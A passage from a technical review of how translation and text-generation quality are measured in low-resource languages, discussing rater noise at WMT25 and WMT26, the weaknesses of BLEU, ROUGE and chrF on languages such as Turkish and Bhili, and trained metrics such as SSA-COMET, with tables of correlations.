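A translation researcher reviewed the errors that raters had marked in Serbian translations and found that they had missed words that do not exist in the language and marked correct passages as wrong. The task had asked for Cyrillic, one of Serbian's two alphabets. Some raters treated every word in Latin letters as an error, but their scores for this fault ranged from 10 to 90. The researcher then re-rated 40 documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro still ranked above the human translation, while Claude 4 and one commercial service dropped.

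Individual ratings are noisy even for the best-resourced languages. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report from the Chinese company Tencent on its translation models, had ten professional annotators score the same 651 translations between Chinese and English from 0 to 100. The ten scores for each translation had a standard deviation of 15.6 points on average. Tencent ran the comparison to show that its own automatic judge gives more consistent scores.

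Noise of that size matters less than it seems to if it is random. With 400 independent ratings, a standard deviation of 15.6 points leaves a system's average uncertain by about 15.6/√400, or 0.8 points. Differences in strictness do not average out over more texts, because a strict rater is strict on every text. Suppose that the strictness of a language's raters varies with a standard deviation of 10 points. The average of four raters is then uncertain by 10/√4, or 5 points, however many texts they read. For a small language, adding a fifth and sixth rater would therefore help more than collecting another thousand ratings from the same four.

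### What the Maasai scores can support

A professional agency produced the human translation into Maasai, and the raters gave it 9.6 out of 100. They scored Gemini 2.5 Pro slightly higher, and the official ranking puts Gemini first and the human translation second.

The agency's translation may have been bad. The raters may also have spoken a different variety of Maasai from the translator's, expected a different spelling, or used the scale in an unintended way. The counts of marked errors make the last possibility hard to dismiss. Across all systems, the Maasai raters marked 1.4 errors per segment, while the Icelandic raters marked 4.9 and still gave scores several times as high. Perhaps the Maasai raters highlighted whole passages as one major error, which would be reasonable for a text in the wrong language. Their agreement was only 0.17, so there is little reason to trust the finer distinctions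 between systems.

The organisers conclude that translation into Maasai is largely unusable. They observed that systems often wrote Swahili instead, which belongs to a different language family. Many Maasai people also speak Swahili, but this observation supports the organisers' conclusion regardless of the scores, because a person who asked for Maasai did not get it.

The score for the human translation into Maasai leaves in doubt whether the rater can recognise good Maasai. Without such a rater, the scores can't establish that machines have caught up with human translators in Maasai, or that Maasai trails Czech by 79 points (88.7 minus 9.8). A simple test would be to include a few passages that Maasai speakers wrote for each other among the translations. If those passages also score 10, the ratings are at fault. A score of 90 would mean that the agency and the machines translated badly.

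Comparisons within one group of raters are more dependable because the same strictness applies to every translation the group reads. The best system into Czech scored 4.2 points above the human translation, while the best into Icelandic scored 9.9 below it. This is decent evidence that machines do worse relative to humans in Icelandic than in Czech, though it assumes that the two human translators were about equally good, and their translations came from different agencies.

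The size of the gap also depends on the system. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 88.7 in Czech and 77.6 in Icelandic, a difference of 11 points. Claude 4 scored 79.6 and 47.8, a difference of 32. Strict Icelandic raters could have lowered both systems' scores, but that would hardly explain why Claude 4's gap was 21 points larger.

### Contrastive ESA and WMT26

The ESA protocol shows a rater one translation at a time. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, put several on the screen together. The rater reads the source document once, marks minor and major errors in each translation, and gives each its own score from 0 to 100 in steps of 5. An error that the rater notices in one translation is then easier to find in its neighbour. Raters can also go back and change earlier scores. Written anchors tie the numbers to the repair that a text needs:

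- 85 to 100: the full meaning in natural language, with little or no proofreading needed.
- 65 to 80: small inaccuracies or awkward spots that need light proofreading.
- 45 to 60: the main ideas come across, but the text needs substantial revision.
- 25 to 40: frequent misreadings that confuse the message and call for a major rewrite.
- 0 to 20: unusable unless someone translates it again.

The clinic's letter fits none of these bands well. Changing one word would fix it, but as written it is wrong about what the patient most needs to know.

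Zouhar and colleagues tried the protocol on WMT25's English to Japanese texts. In a small trial that showed one translation at a time, the clearer instructions and anchors alone cut the average disagreement between two raters from 15.9 points to 13.4, although each segment took slightly longer. In a larger trial with ten translations of each text, showing three at a time worked best, cutting time per segment from 77.8 seconds to 53.7 and disagreement from 20.0 points to 17.0. Raters who scored the same translation twice were no more consistent with themselves than before.

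Raters in the trial gave higher scores when they saw two translations at once than when they saw one at a time. The weakest system's average rose from 58.0 to 68.7, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 80.4 to 85.4, although the translations were the same. The order of the systems hardly changed. The paper barely discusses this effect, but it is the trial's most useful result for comparing languages. If a change of screen layout can move an average by five or ten points within one language, differences of that size between two languages with different raters mean very little.

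WMT26, which met in Budapest in October 2026, adopted contrastive rating. According to the task description (WMT, 2026), the organisers planned human ratings for every submitted system except obviously broken ones, so they would no longer use automatic scores to choose which systems people judge. The 23 language directions include three small European languages new to the competition: Northern Sámi, and Ligurian and Ladin, both spoken in Italy. For the latter two, the organisers worked with the Council for Ligurian Linguistic Heritage and the Istitut Ladin Micurà de Rü, a cultural institute. Such bodies know who writes the language well, which a general crowd platform may not, so working with them could prevent a repeat of the Maasai problem.

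Several changes make WMT26 hard to compare with WMT25. WMT26 dropped Bhojpuri and Maasai, and its only language from Africa is Egyptian Arabic. It also gave systems extra instructions with each text, such as to use a formal tone, and counted ignoring them as an error. Many language pairs have no human reference translation. Translators who wrote one were encouraged to start from machine output, although a reference made that way is a weaker standard for judging machine translation.

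The findings paper, listed in the programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* as *Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale*, is the first place to look for current human scores for the three small languages, Ligurian, Ladin and Northern Sámi. Developers' own reports are a poor substitute. *Hy-MT3*, for example, gives WMT26 results for 20 language pairs but leaves out these three languages. The entries in the programme also suggest that work on these languages is far from ordinary practice. One team built its Northern Sámi system by combining dictionaries and adapting hand-written rules, a method that developers for large languages gave up long ago.

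### Summaries and open-ended writing

A summary or an essay has no single source sentence to check it against, so raters usually score several qualities separately. In WMT25's Multilingual Instruction task, described by Kocmi and colleagues, raters gave scores from 1 to 7. They judged open-ended writing on instruction following, naturalness and coherence, and summaries on faithfulness to the originals, coverage of the main points, naturalness and coherence. Separate scores can show, for example, that a system is faithful but stilted in one language, which a single score would hide.

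Only the translation part of the task covers the 30 languages it is often cited for. Open-ended writing covers 20 combinations of language and script, with human ratings in 10, and summarisation covers 14 languages. The writing prompts began as 100 English questions, some written by the organisers and the rest by language models working from those examples. In 46 of them, the organisers replaced the name of a language or country with a blank for the local one. Language models then adapted the questions, and native speakers corrected them. This avoids asking an Icelander about American idioms, for example, but the topics still come from the original English questions.

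In the summary task, a system summarizes several reviews of a product or restaurant, written in different languages, in a single language. In 86% of cases, none of the reviews is in the language of the summary. The task therefore partly tests comprehension, and a poor Turkish summary could result from misreading a Swedish review.

The organisers report large differences between languages and persistent trouble with writing across languages. However, the task provides little evidence about low-resource languages, since it includes none with as little digital text as Maasai. Nearly all the summary languages, which range from Arabic to Turkish, have plenty of digital text. Among the writing languages, Kannada and Icelandic probably have the least.

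In *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies* (October 2026), Sinanta, Al Kautsar and colleagues asked three of the cheaper commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, to write sentences and short paragraphs in six lower-resource Southeast Asian languages. Two native speakers per language rated fluency from 1 to 5 without knowing which model or prompt had produced each text. The researchers also measured wrong-language output as the share of words missing from a dictionary of the language. To measure lexical diversity, they took every run of one to five consecutive words and divided the number of distinct runs made up only of dictionary words by the total number of runs. A score of 1 would mean no repetition and no unknown words.

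With a plain request to write about a topic, five of the languages came out like this:

| Language | Fluency, five-word sentences | Fluency, paragraphs | Words not in the dictionary | Lexical diversity, paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 4.99 | 4.76 | 2.8% | 0.55 |
| Vietnamese | 4.67 | 4.72 | 1.5% | 0.51 |
| Javanese | 3.96 | 4.39 | 25.2% | 0.24 |
| Minangkabau | 3.50 | 3.42 | 37.0% | 0.18 |
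| Acehnese | 3.07 | 2.63 | 41.3% | 0.14 |

The text gets worse on every measure as resources shrink, but two of the measures depend on the same dictionaries. A word can be missing from a dictionary because it is Indonesian, or because it is a name, an inflected form or a word the compilers never recorded, and dictionaries of small languages tend to be less complete. The 41.3% figure for Acehnese therefore probably overstates how much of the output is in the wrong language. The diversity score also falls whenever a word is missing from the dictionary, so incomplete dictionaries lower it too. The fluency ratings do not depend on the dictionaries and still fall, which makes the overall trend credible. However, a different pair of raters scored each language, so as at WMT25, differences in the ratings may partly reflect how strict the raters were.

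The researchers then gave the models three examples by a native speaker and 300 words from the dictionary to choose from. In Minangkabau, raters' fluency scores for paragraphs rose from 3.42 to 3.92, and the share of unknown words fell from 37.0% to 6.4%. The raters' scores are better evidence of improvement, because some of the fall in unknown words was automatic: the models were choosing words from the same dictionary that the researchers used to check them. In Vietnamese, which the models already wrote well, the same help lowered fluency in paragraphs from 4.72 to 3.54, presumably because the models added words that did not fit. Lexical diversity rose in both languages, so an evaluator who measured only diversity would have reported an improvement in Vietnamese even though raters found the text less fluent.

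A narrow range of scores again lowered the measured agreement between the two raters. In Indonesian, their rank correlation was 0.24 because nearly every text got the top mark, leaving little to rank. In Acehnese, where quality varied, it was 0.77.

### How large the gap is now

The gap is probably now small for the strongest models in languages with a moderate amount of text, but still wide for small models and for the smallest languages. Most of the recent evidence for the small gap comes from automatic scores or from companies with a commercial interest in the results.

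*Hy-MT3*, from November 2026, has the widest recent comparison. Tencent tested many systems on translating FLORES-200 sentences to and from English, in 31 mostly well-resourced languages and 64 others with fewer resources. Two language-model judges, Tencent's own and an older one called GEMBA, scored the translations from 0 to 100. For each judge, the table shows the average score for the 31 languages minus the average for the 64.

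| System | Better-resourced languages | Lower-resource languages | Gap | Gap according to GEMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.1 | 95.1 | −0.1 | 2.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95.2 | 93.8 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Hy-MT3, largest version | 94.8 | 92.7 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| Microsoft Translator | 89.1 | 79.4 | 9.7 | 9.2 |
| Gemma 4 E2B, a small open model | 84.9 | 59.1 | 25.8 | 27.2 |

The difference between large and small systems is too big for a quirk of the judge to explain, but for the top models, the two judges disagree on whether a gap exists. These models also score near the ceiling of an old public test, and half of the translations are into English, which tests understanding of the small language rather than writing in it. A gap of one or two points on this test could therefore coexist with a much larger gap in quality when a speaker of a small language asks the same model to write a letter.

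Tencent's models show how fast a gap can close once a developer works on it. The new version scored 92.7 on the 64 languages when paired with English, up from 67.8 for the previous version, which did not officially cover them. That is a large improvement, though Tencent chose the test, the judge and the languages.

TrainAI, a division of the translation and AI training data company RWS, compared the quality of language models' free writing in many languages. Williams (2026) reports in *RWS study finds multilingual AI gaps are narrowing* that Google's Gemini Pro scored above 4.5 out of 5 in Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda. Earlier versions had struggled to produce coherent text in that language. RWS also found that the gap between English and lower-resource languages had narrowed significantly. Williams gives neither the English score nor the earlier Kinyarwanda score, so readers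 cannot work out how much the gap narrowed. The article also does not describe the raters. RWS sells human checking of AI output, so it has no obvious interest in reporting that the models have improved, but it does stand to benefit from its advice to test every new release.

The study's data give that advice some support. The newest GPT model in the study did worse than smaller models on several writing tasks where its predecessor had kept up with them. A Kinyarwanda speaker may therefore get worse text after their provider switches models, even if the average gap shrinks that year.

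## Metrics that count overlap with a reference

An evaluator who cannot find or pay raters can still use an overlap metric, which counts the words or character sequences that a system's output shares with a reference. It runs in seconds, and because it needs no training data, it works in any language that has a reference. But its scores depend on assumptions about words, spaces and spelling that suit English better than many low-resource languages.

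### BLEU and ROUGE

The best-known overlap metric comes from Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU* (2002). Its premise is that a translation is better the closer it comes to a professional human one. For runs of one, two, three and four words, a program works out what share of the runs in the output also occur in the reference. It credits a word only as often as the reference contains it. Against "The cat is on the mat", an output that repeats "the" seven times therefore matches two words out of seven instead of all seven. BLEU is the geometric mean of the four shares, p₁ to p₄, times a brevity penalty, BP:

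BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BLEU's brevity penalty (BP) is 1 when the output is longer than the reference. Otherwise it is e^(1 − r/c), where r and c are the lengths of the reference and the output in words. Without the penalty, a system could score well by writing only a few words that are likely to be in the reference. BLEU calculates the shares of matching word sequences over a whole test set, and most papers multiply the final score by 100.

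ROUGE, which Lin presented in *ROUGE* (2004), applies a similar idea to summaries. It divides by the length of the reference, so a summary scores well if it covers what the human summary covered:

ROUGE-N = shared runs of N words ÷ all runs of N words in the reference

A variant called ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. It divides the length of that series by the length of the reference (recall) and by the length of the output (precision), then combines the two. In one of Lin's examples, the reference is "police killed the gunman". The output "police kill the gunman" gets 0.75, the same score it would get with an unrelated word in place of "kill". The output "the gunman kill police" gets 0.5, even though it reverses who killed whom.

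Both metrics depend on where words begin and end. Chinese, Japanese and Thai do not put spaces between words, so a program has to divide the text first, and dividing it differently changes the score. *Beyond N-Grams* (Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty, 2025) points out that some ROUGE programs also discard characters outside the Latin alphabet. These programs could remove nearly all the text of a Hebrew or Amharic summary before counting any overlap.

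Words must also match letter for letter, which matters more in languages that express a whole phrase in one word. In a ten-word sentence, one wrong word near the middle breaks four of the seven four-word sequences. If another language expresses the same content in five words, one wrong word in the middle breaks both of its four-word sequences.

### chrF, chrF++ and spBLEU

chrF compares runs of one to six characters. For each length, a program calculates precision (the share of the output's runs that occur in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's runs that occur in the output). It averages each over the six lengths to get P and R, and combines them:

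chrF = (1 + β²) × P × R ÷ (β² × P + R)

The usual β is 2, which gives recall more weight than precision. *CHRF++* (Popović, 2017) added single words and pairs of adjacent words to the average. Word-based scores had often been too low for good translations, while chrF seemed slightly too high for some bad ones. The addition raised the average correlation with human scores only slightly, from 0.574 to 0.585, and the tests covered translation into only English and Russian. Popović kept plain chrF for Chinese because it is unclear what counts as a word.

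chrF still depends on the script. *Building Machine Translation Systems for the Next Thousand Languages* (2022), which relied almost entirely on chrF, notes that Oromo spelling has many doubled letters, which may inflate its scores. Arabic and Hebrew usually leave out short vowels, so a run of six letters covers more of a sentence and is probably harder to match.

Goyal and colleagues introduced spBLEU with FLORES-101. It calculates BLEU on the pieces that a single tokenizer produces for all languages, so it needs neither spaces between words nor language-specific rules. But tokenizers cut some languages into shorter pieces than others. Four pieces might cover one word in one language and a whole phrase in another, so the same spBLEU score doesn't necessarily mean the same quality.

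### One wrong letter in Turkish

The Turkish word "evlerimizden" means "from our houses". "Ev" is house, "-ler" makes it plural, "-imiz" means our and "-den" means from. If the reference is "evlerimizden" and a system writes "evlerinizden" ("from your houses"), no word matches, whereas the same error in English leaves two of the three words matching.

Most of the Turkish letters do match: 11 of 12 single letters, 9 of 11 pairs, 7 of 10 triples, 5 of 9 runs of four, 3 of 8 runs of five and 1 of 7 runs of six. Both words have twelve letters, so precision equals recall, and chrF is the average of these six shares, 58 out of 100. The table adds the English version of the error and a harmless change of wording. As is usual, chrF is calculated without spaces.

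| Output | Reference | Words matched | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| evlerinizden (from your houses) | evlerimizden | 0 of 1 | 58 |
| from your houses | from our houses | 2 of 3 | 73 |
| from our homes | from our houses | 2 of 3 | 66 |

Word matching penalises languages with long inflected words. When one Turkish word expresses what takes three words in English, a single mistake loses all the credit in Turkish but only a third in English. Character matching shrinks this difference, but a gap of 15 points remains.

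Character matching can also give too much credit to a mistranslation. "From our homes" has the right meaning, yet it scores seven points less than "from your houses", which says the houses belong to someone else. In Turkish, "our houses" and "your houses" differ by only one letter, so in a long sentence the error would hardly lower chrF.

How much this matters depends on what is missing. *Neural Machine Translation for the Indigenous Languages of the Americas* (2023) gives an example from Wixarika, a language of Mexico. One word of "I have two brothers" contains a small element, "p+", that has no equivalent in Spanish, and a system translating from Spanish easily leaves it out. chrF still gives credit for the rest of the word, which seems fairer than treating the whole word as wrong. But chrF would give much the same credit if the system had left out the element that shows whose brothers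 they are.

### Summaries in eight languages

Mondshine and colleagues tested how well overlap metrics agree with human raters in languages that build words differently. They chose two languages from each of four groups: isolating, agglutinative, low fusional and high fusional. Isolating languages mostly have one unit of meaning per word. Agglutinative languages, such as Turkish, string clearly separate units together. Fusional languages merge several meanings into one ending, such as the "ó" of Spanish "habló", which marks both past tense and third person singular.

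One language in each pair was meant to be low-resource, which the study defines as less than 0.1% of the training text of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. Turkish, with 0.06%, counts as low-resource, but Arabic, with only 0.03%, counts as high-resource, partly because Arabic raters were easier to find. Of the four languages labelled low-resource, only Yoruba has little digital text by most other measures.

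GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 summarised 400 news articles per language. Mondshine and colleagues damaged a third of the summaries, for example by swapping names or putting verbs into their dictionary form, because undamaged summaries had received scores too similar to compare. Three people then rated each summary from 1 to 4 for coherence and for completeness. The table shows correlations with the coherence ratings. The researchers adapted COMET, a neural model trained on human ratings of translations, to summaries.

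| Language | Group | ROUGE-L | ROUGE-L on tokenizer pieces | chrF | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | isolating | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Yoruba | isolating | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Japanese | agglutinative | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Turkish | agglutinative | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Spanish | low fusional | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Ukrainian | low fusional | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
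| Arabic | high fusional | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Hebrew | high fusional | −0.26 | 0.46 | −0.21 | 0.38 |

Nearly all of these correlations are weak. Even ROUGE-L's 0.34 in Turkish accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the ratings. Turkish's lead is surprising, given how much a differently inflected word can lower a score. The damage may partly explain it, since a metric that requires exact word forms gives lower scores to text whose verbs have lost their endings.

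When Mondshine and colleagues pooled the languages by group, ROUGE-L's correlation was 0.19 for isolating languages, 0.23 for agglutinative, 0.11 for low fusional and −0.23 for high fusional. They conclude that overlap metrics work poorly for fusional languages. But the negative correlation comes entirely from Hebrew, since the correlation for Arabic alone is slightly positive. Something is also wrong with the Hebrew ratings, because their reported coherence average of 3.8 and standard deviation of 1.1 can't both be right on a scale that ends at 4. Perhaps the Hebrew raters used a different scale.

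chrF's pooled figure for the high fusional group is stranger still. It is −0.46, lower than the figure for either language alone. This can happen when the averages of two languages differ. Raters gave the Hebrew summaries 3.8 on average and the Arabic ones 2.6. If chrF was lower in Hebrew than in Arabic, the difference between the languages would pull the pooled correlation down. The figure would then partly reflect cross-lingual scoring bias, although its purpose was to measure agreement with raters.

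The tokenizer column gives the correlations when ROUGE-L compares fragments produced by a multilingual language model's tokenizer instead of words separated by spaces. In Hebrew, the correlation rose from −0.26 to 0.46. Hebrew attaches "and", "the" and "in" to the next word, so splitting words lets a noun match even when the prefix differs. The change was small in the other languages, and in Chinese, Yoruba and Turkish the correlation fell.

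Mondshine and colleagues also reduced words to their dictionary forms before calculating BLEU, which changed the correlation for the high fusional group from −0.30 to 0.30. This fix is risky for translation because "evlerimizden" and "evlerinizden" both reduce to "ev", so the wrong translation would count as a perfect match instead of no match.

The study's Yoruba results don't support its recommendation to use trained metrics such as COMET over overlap metrics, particularly for low-resource languages. COMET's correlation in Yoruba was 0.01 for coherence and 0.06 for completeness, compared with 0.14 and 0.12 for ROUGE-L. These differences are small, and the Yoruba figures are not very stable. BLEU's correlation with completeness, for example, is −0.38 by one method of calculation and 0.11 by another. Still, the results give no reason to drop overlap metrics in Yoruba.

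### Ratings of translations into and out of Bhili

About 13 million people in western and central India speak Bhili, which is related to Gujarati and uses the same script as Hindi. Singh, Bhardwaj and colleagues (*Leveraging the Cross-Domain & Cross-Linguistic Corpus for Low Resource NMT*, 2025) had translators build a collection of 110,000 sentences in Bhili, Hindi and English, and used it to train and test translation systems. They then had eight systems translate 250 segments in each of four translation directions. Two bilingual experts per direction marked errors and their severity under a version of MQM, without knowing which system produced each translation.

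chrF++ agreed with the raters better than spBLEU, the only other metric in the comparison, in all four directions. The table gives the correlation of chrF++ with the MQM scores for individual segments.

| Direction | Agreement between raters | chrF++ and raters |
|---|---|---|
| Bhili to Hindi | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Bhili to English | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Hindi to Bhili | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| English to Bhili | 0.53 | 0.22 |

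This evidence supports choosing chrF++ over spBLEU for Bhili, but it gives little reason to trust chrF++ scores. A correlation of 0.22 means that the metric accounts for about 5% of the variation in the ratings of translations from English into Bhili. Averages over many segments are usually more reliable than single scores, so chrF++ may still rank clearly different systems correctly. But it agrees least with the ratings when systems translate into Bhili, the ability that matters most to Bhili speakers.

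Singh and colleagues suggest that the agreement is weak because of mistranslated words and cultural errors, which lost the systems the most points under MQM. Such errors can change the meaning completely while altering few characters. Another possible reason is that the English references in the collection were machine-translated from Hindi, so a score for translation into English partly measures similarity to another machine's output.

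### One reference where spelling or dialect varies

Scoring against a single reference treats one translator's choices as the only correct ones. Papineni and colleagues found that even in English, the same human translator scored 0.35 against four references and 0.26 against two. They considered one reference per text acceptable for comparing systems if the references came from several translators, because individual habits would then cancel out. For a low-resource language, one agency or even one person may have written all the references.

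Where a language has no standard spelling, overlap metrics can penalize a system for spelling a word differently from the reference translator. In one of Singh and colleagues' Bhili examples, the reference for "my dear countrymen" begins with "mharan", while a system wrote "mara". These appear to be variants of the same word, and another Bhili sentence in the evaluation data uses "mara" for "my". BLEU gives the system no credit for the word, and chrF gives it partial credit. The researchers also faulted the translation for lacking "johar", a Bhili greeting. A reader may well notice that the greeting is missing, but the overlap score does not distinguish a missing word from a harmless difference in spelling.

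Dialects cause the same problem on a larger scale. Bhili speakers live in four Indian states, but the collection represents only the dialect of Jhabua, in Madhya Pradesh. A system that wrote excellent Bhili in a Rajasthan dialect would probably lose points on many words. The score would also be misleadingly high if a system wrote perfect Jhabua dialect for a user who had asked for another one.

Evaluators can reduce these effects at moderate cost:

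- Have a speaker of another dialect write a second reference for part of the test, and count the better match for each sentence.
- Convert both texts to the same character encoding, since some accented letters have two encodings that look identical on screen.
- Where people spell a word in several accepted ways, agree on one form with native speakers and convert both texts to it before scoring. Report the score before and after, because the difference shows how much of the loss came from spelling.

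The last step needs care. Removing tone marks from Yoruba, for example, would avoid penalising writers who leave them out, but it would also hide errors in words that differ only in tone.

### When overlap scores widen or narrow the gap

Overlap metrics overstate a language gap when correct text in the low-resource language matches its reference less often than correct text in the high-resource language. Long inflected words, variable spelling, dialect differences and faulty references all reduce these matches. Giving French four references and Yoruba one also puts Yoruba at a disadvantage. Word-based metrics are usually affected most.

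Overlap metrics understate the gap when bad text in the low-resource language still matches the reference. chrF gives partial credit for a word with the wrong ending, and also for words from a close relative of the requested language. Singh and colleagues found that their best system often inserted Gujarati words into Bhili, and the two languages share much of their vocabulary. If the references are themselves in the wrong variety, like the nearly identical Arabic dialect files in FLORES, the metric doesn't penalize output in that variety at all. Overlap metrics can also understate the gap by scoring good text in the high-resource language too low. Excellent translators choose different wordings, so a very good French translation may score little higher than an adequate one. Popović found that word-based scores are often too low for good translations, and the best translations are mostly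 in high-resource languages.

Several of these effects can occur in the same test, and their combined result is hard to predict. Singh and colleagues' best system scored 37.6 on spBLEU when translating from Bhili into Hindi and 11.3 in the opposite direction, a ratio of 3.3. On chrF++, it scored 60.6 and 42.3, a ratio of 1.4. Neither ratio measures how much worse the Bhili output is to a reader.

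### Why overlap metrics are still worth computing

Errors in an overlap metric are easier to trace than errors in a trained metric because overlap scores don't depend on what a model has learned about a language. Anyone can compare the output with the reference and see which words or letters failed to match. A trained metric may have learned little or nothing about the language, and an evaluator without human ratings cannot easily find that out. Some serious failures also clearly lower an overlap score. If a system writes Swahili when asked for Maasai, its output will share few words with a Maasai reference, however fluent the Swahili is.

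Overlap metrics are most useful for comparing versions of one system in one language against the same references. If chrF falls by ten points after an update, a native speaker should read a sample of the output. An implausibly high score is also a warning sign. A model that Singh and colleagues trained on textbook sentences scored 87 on chrF++ when translating other textbook sentences from English into Bhili. No other model in that experiment scored above 44 into Bhili on any kind of text. Unless the figure is a misprint, some test sentences were probably in the training data.

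Overlap metrics therefore remain in use where better-tested alternatives are missing. WMT25's organisers used only chrF++ to rank systems automatically in Maasai and Bhojpuri. *Nsanku* (2026), a test of language models in Ghanaian languages, reports BLEU to allow comparison with earlier African-language work, and chrF because it suits the structure of these languages better. Reporting both is sensible, but both scores depend on the same reference, so they can be wrong for the same reason.

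A second human translation of a hundred test sentences makes either score easier to interpret. A system's chrF score of 42 against the existing Bhili reference may be respectable if a competent translator scores 45 against the same reference, but it is probably poor if the translator scores 75.

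## Trained metrics

An overlap metric marks down "homes" where the reference has "houses". A trained metric, which predicts the score a person would give, can learn that the two words mean nearly the same thing. With enough training text and ratings in a language, its scores match human ratings much more closely than an overlap metric's do. It still returns a score for a language with very little training data, and nothing in that score shows that it may be less reliable.

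### From texts to a score

Most trained metrics follow the design of COMET, which dates from 2020. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), who adapted it to African languages in *SSA-COMET*, describe how it works:

1. A multilingual encoder, a language model that has learned from unlabelled text in many languages, turns each text into a vector, or list of numbers. COMET encodes the source, the system's output and the reference separately. Texts with similar meanings should get similar vectors, even in different languages.
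2. A small neural network takes the combined vectors and returns one number, the predicted score ŝ.
3. In training, developers compare ŝ with the score s that a person gave the same translation. They adjust the model to make the average of (ŝ − s)² as small as possible over many thousands of rated translations. Fitting a model to predict a number in this way is called regression.

Alastruey and colleagues give the arithmetic for BLASER 3, Meta's reference-free metric. Let u be the vector of the source and v the vector of the translation, each with 1,024 numbers. The network receives four blocks side by side:

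[u, v, |u − v|, u × v]

The subtraction and multiplication are done number by number, so the network gets 4,096 numbers in all. If a translation has lost part of the meaning, u and v should differ, and the block |u − v| makes that difference easy for the network to detect.

xCOMET uses COMET's encoder, XLM-R, and marks the errors it detects as well as giving a score from 0 to 1. Google's MetricX starts from another multilingual model, mT5, and predicts a penalty from 0 to 25, which WMT prints with a minus sign so that higher is better. CometKiwi compares the output with the source alone. xCOMET and MetricX can also run without a reference. Developers sometimes replace the encoder between versions: Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, rebuilt MetricX on Gemma 3, a more recent language model. A weakness in one version may therefore be gone in the next, and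 a score means little without the version number.

### Where a language can be missing

If a language is missing from the encoder's training text, the encoder has no good way to turn its sentences into vectors, and the later steps work on something close to noise. A language can also be in that text but missing from the human ratings. The metric then has to apply what it learned from errors in languages such as German or Chinese to a language in which people make and notice different errors.

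Metrics for African languages gained a specialised encoder first and ratings for those languages later. The original COMET agreed poorly with human raters on African languages. AfriCOMET, which appeared in 2024, used an encoder specialised in African languages but was trained on ratings for non-African ones. Version 1.0 had an encoder for 20 African languages, and version 1.1 had one for 76. Li and colleagues built SSA-COMET by keeping the larger encoder and adding ratings for African languages.

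For those ratings, six systems translated 1,500 news sentences that exist in both English and French. Two native speakers per language marked errors and scored each translation from 0 to 100 for faithfulness to the meaning. Together with a separately collected set for Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique, this gave over 63,000 ratings in 13 language pairs (some descriptions list 14). The table shows rank correlations with the raters' scores on translations held back from training.

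| Language | chrF++ | COMET (2022) | AfriCOMET 1.0 | AfriCOMET 1.1 | SSA-COMET | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Hausa | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Luo | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Twi | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Wolof | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Emakhuwa | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
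| Average of ten languages | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The larger encoder made a big difference in Luo (0.50 to 0.69) but none in Hausa. Adding African ratings helped most in Wolof (0.52 to 0.73) and also helped in Twi (0.60 to 0.70). Emakhuwa had neither advantage, because the encoder was not trained on any Emakhuwa text and Li and colleagues used their Emakhuwa ratings only for testing. In that language, chrF++ scores matched the raters' judgments better than those of any trained metric in the study.

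Some of these figures probably overstate how well the metrics work. Li and colleagues cleaned their data by removing translations that people rated among the best but chrF scored among the worst, and the reverse. This removed some of chrF's most obvious mistakes, so its lead over the 2022 COMET may be smaller on uncleaned data. SSA-COMET, unlike the other metrics, was also trained on ratings from the same raters and translations from the same systems that appear in the test. And because the ratings cover only meaning, SSA-COMET has had little chance to learn to recognize unnatural Twi.

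The two Zulu raters hardly agreed (rank correlation of 0.11), and the Igbo raters agreed only a little more (0.25). Li and colleagues left both languages out of the test, so the study does not measure how well SSA-COMET works in either.

The last column of the table shows results for an LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Li and colleagues gave it the raters' instructions and five rated examples, and it matched SSA-COMET overall. Without a reference it scored slightly higher, at 0.60 against 0.58, and its advantage in Emakhuwa was large. SSA-COMET costs several orders of magnitude less to run, which matters to a university group scoring a hundred thousand sentences.

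### The WMT25 automatic ranking

For the automatic ranking that decided which WMT25 systems people would rate, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, combined five scores: xCOMET, MetricX, CometKiwi, and the LLM judge GEMBA run once with GPT-4.1 and once with Cohere's Command A. For each metric they averaged a system's scores over all paragraphs to get x, and then put the metrics on a common scale:

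z = (x − median) ÷ (best − 25th percentile)

The organisers calculated the median, the best score and the 25th percentile across all systems in that language pair. Dividing by the distance from the best score to the 25th percentile keeps one very low-scoring system from pushing the other systems' z values close together. The organisers then averaged z over the metrics and rescaled the result so that the best system gets 1 and the worst of N systems gets N.

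Averaging metrics makes sense only if they measure roughly the same thing. The organisers therefore calculated the correlation for each of the ten pairs among the five metrics, using about 14,000 paragraph scores per language.

| Target language | GPT-4.1 judge and xCOMET | CometKiwi and MetricX | Average of all ten pairs | Average without xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
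| Czech | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
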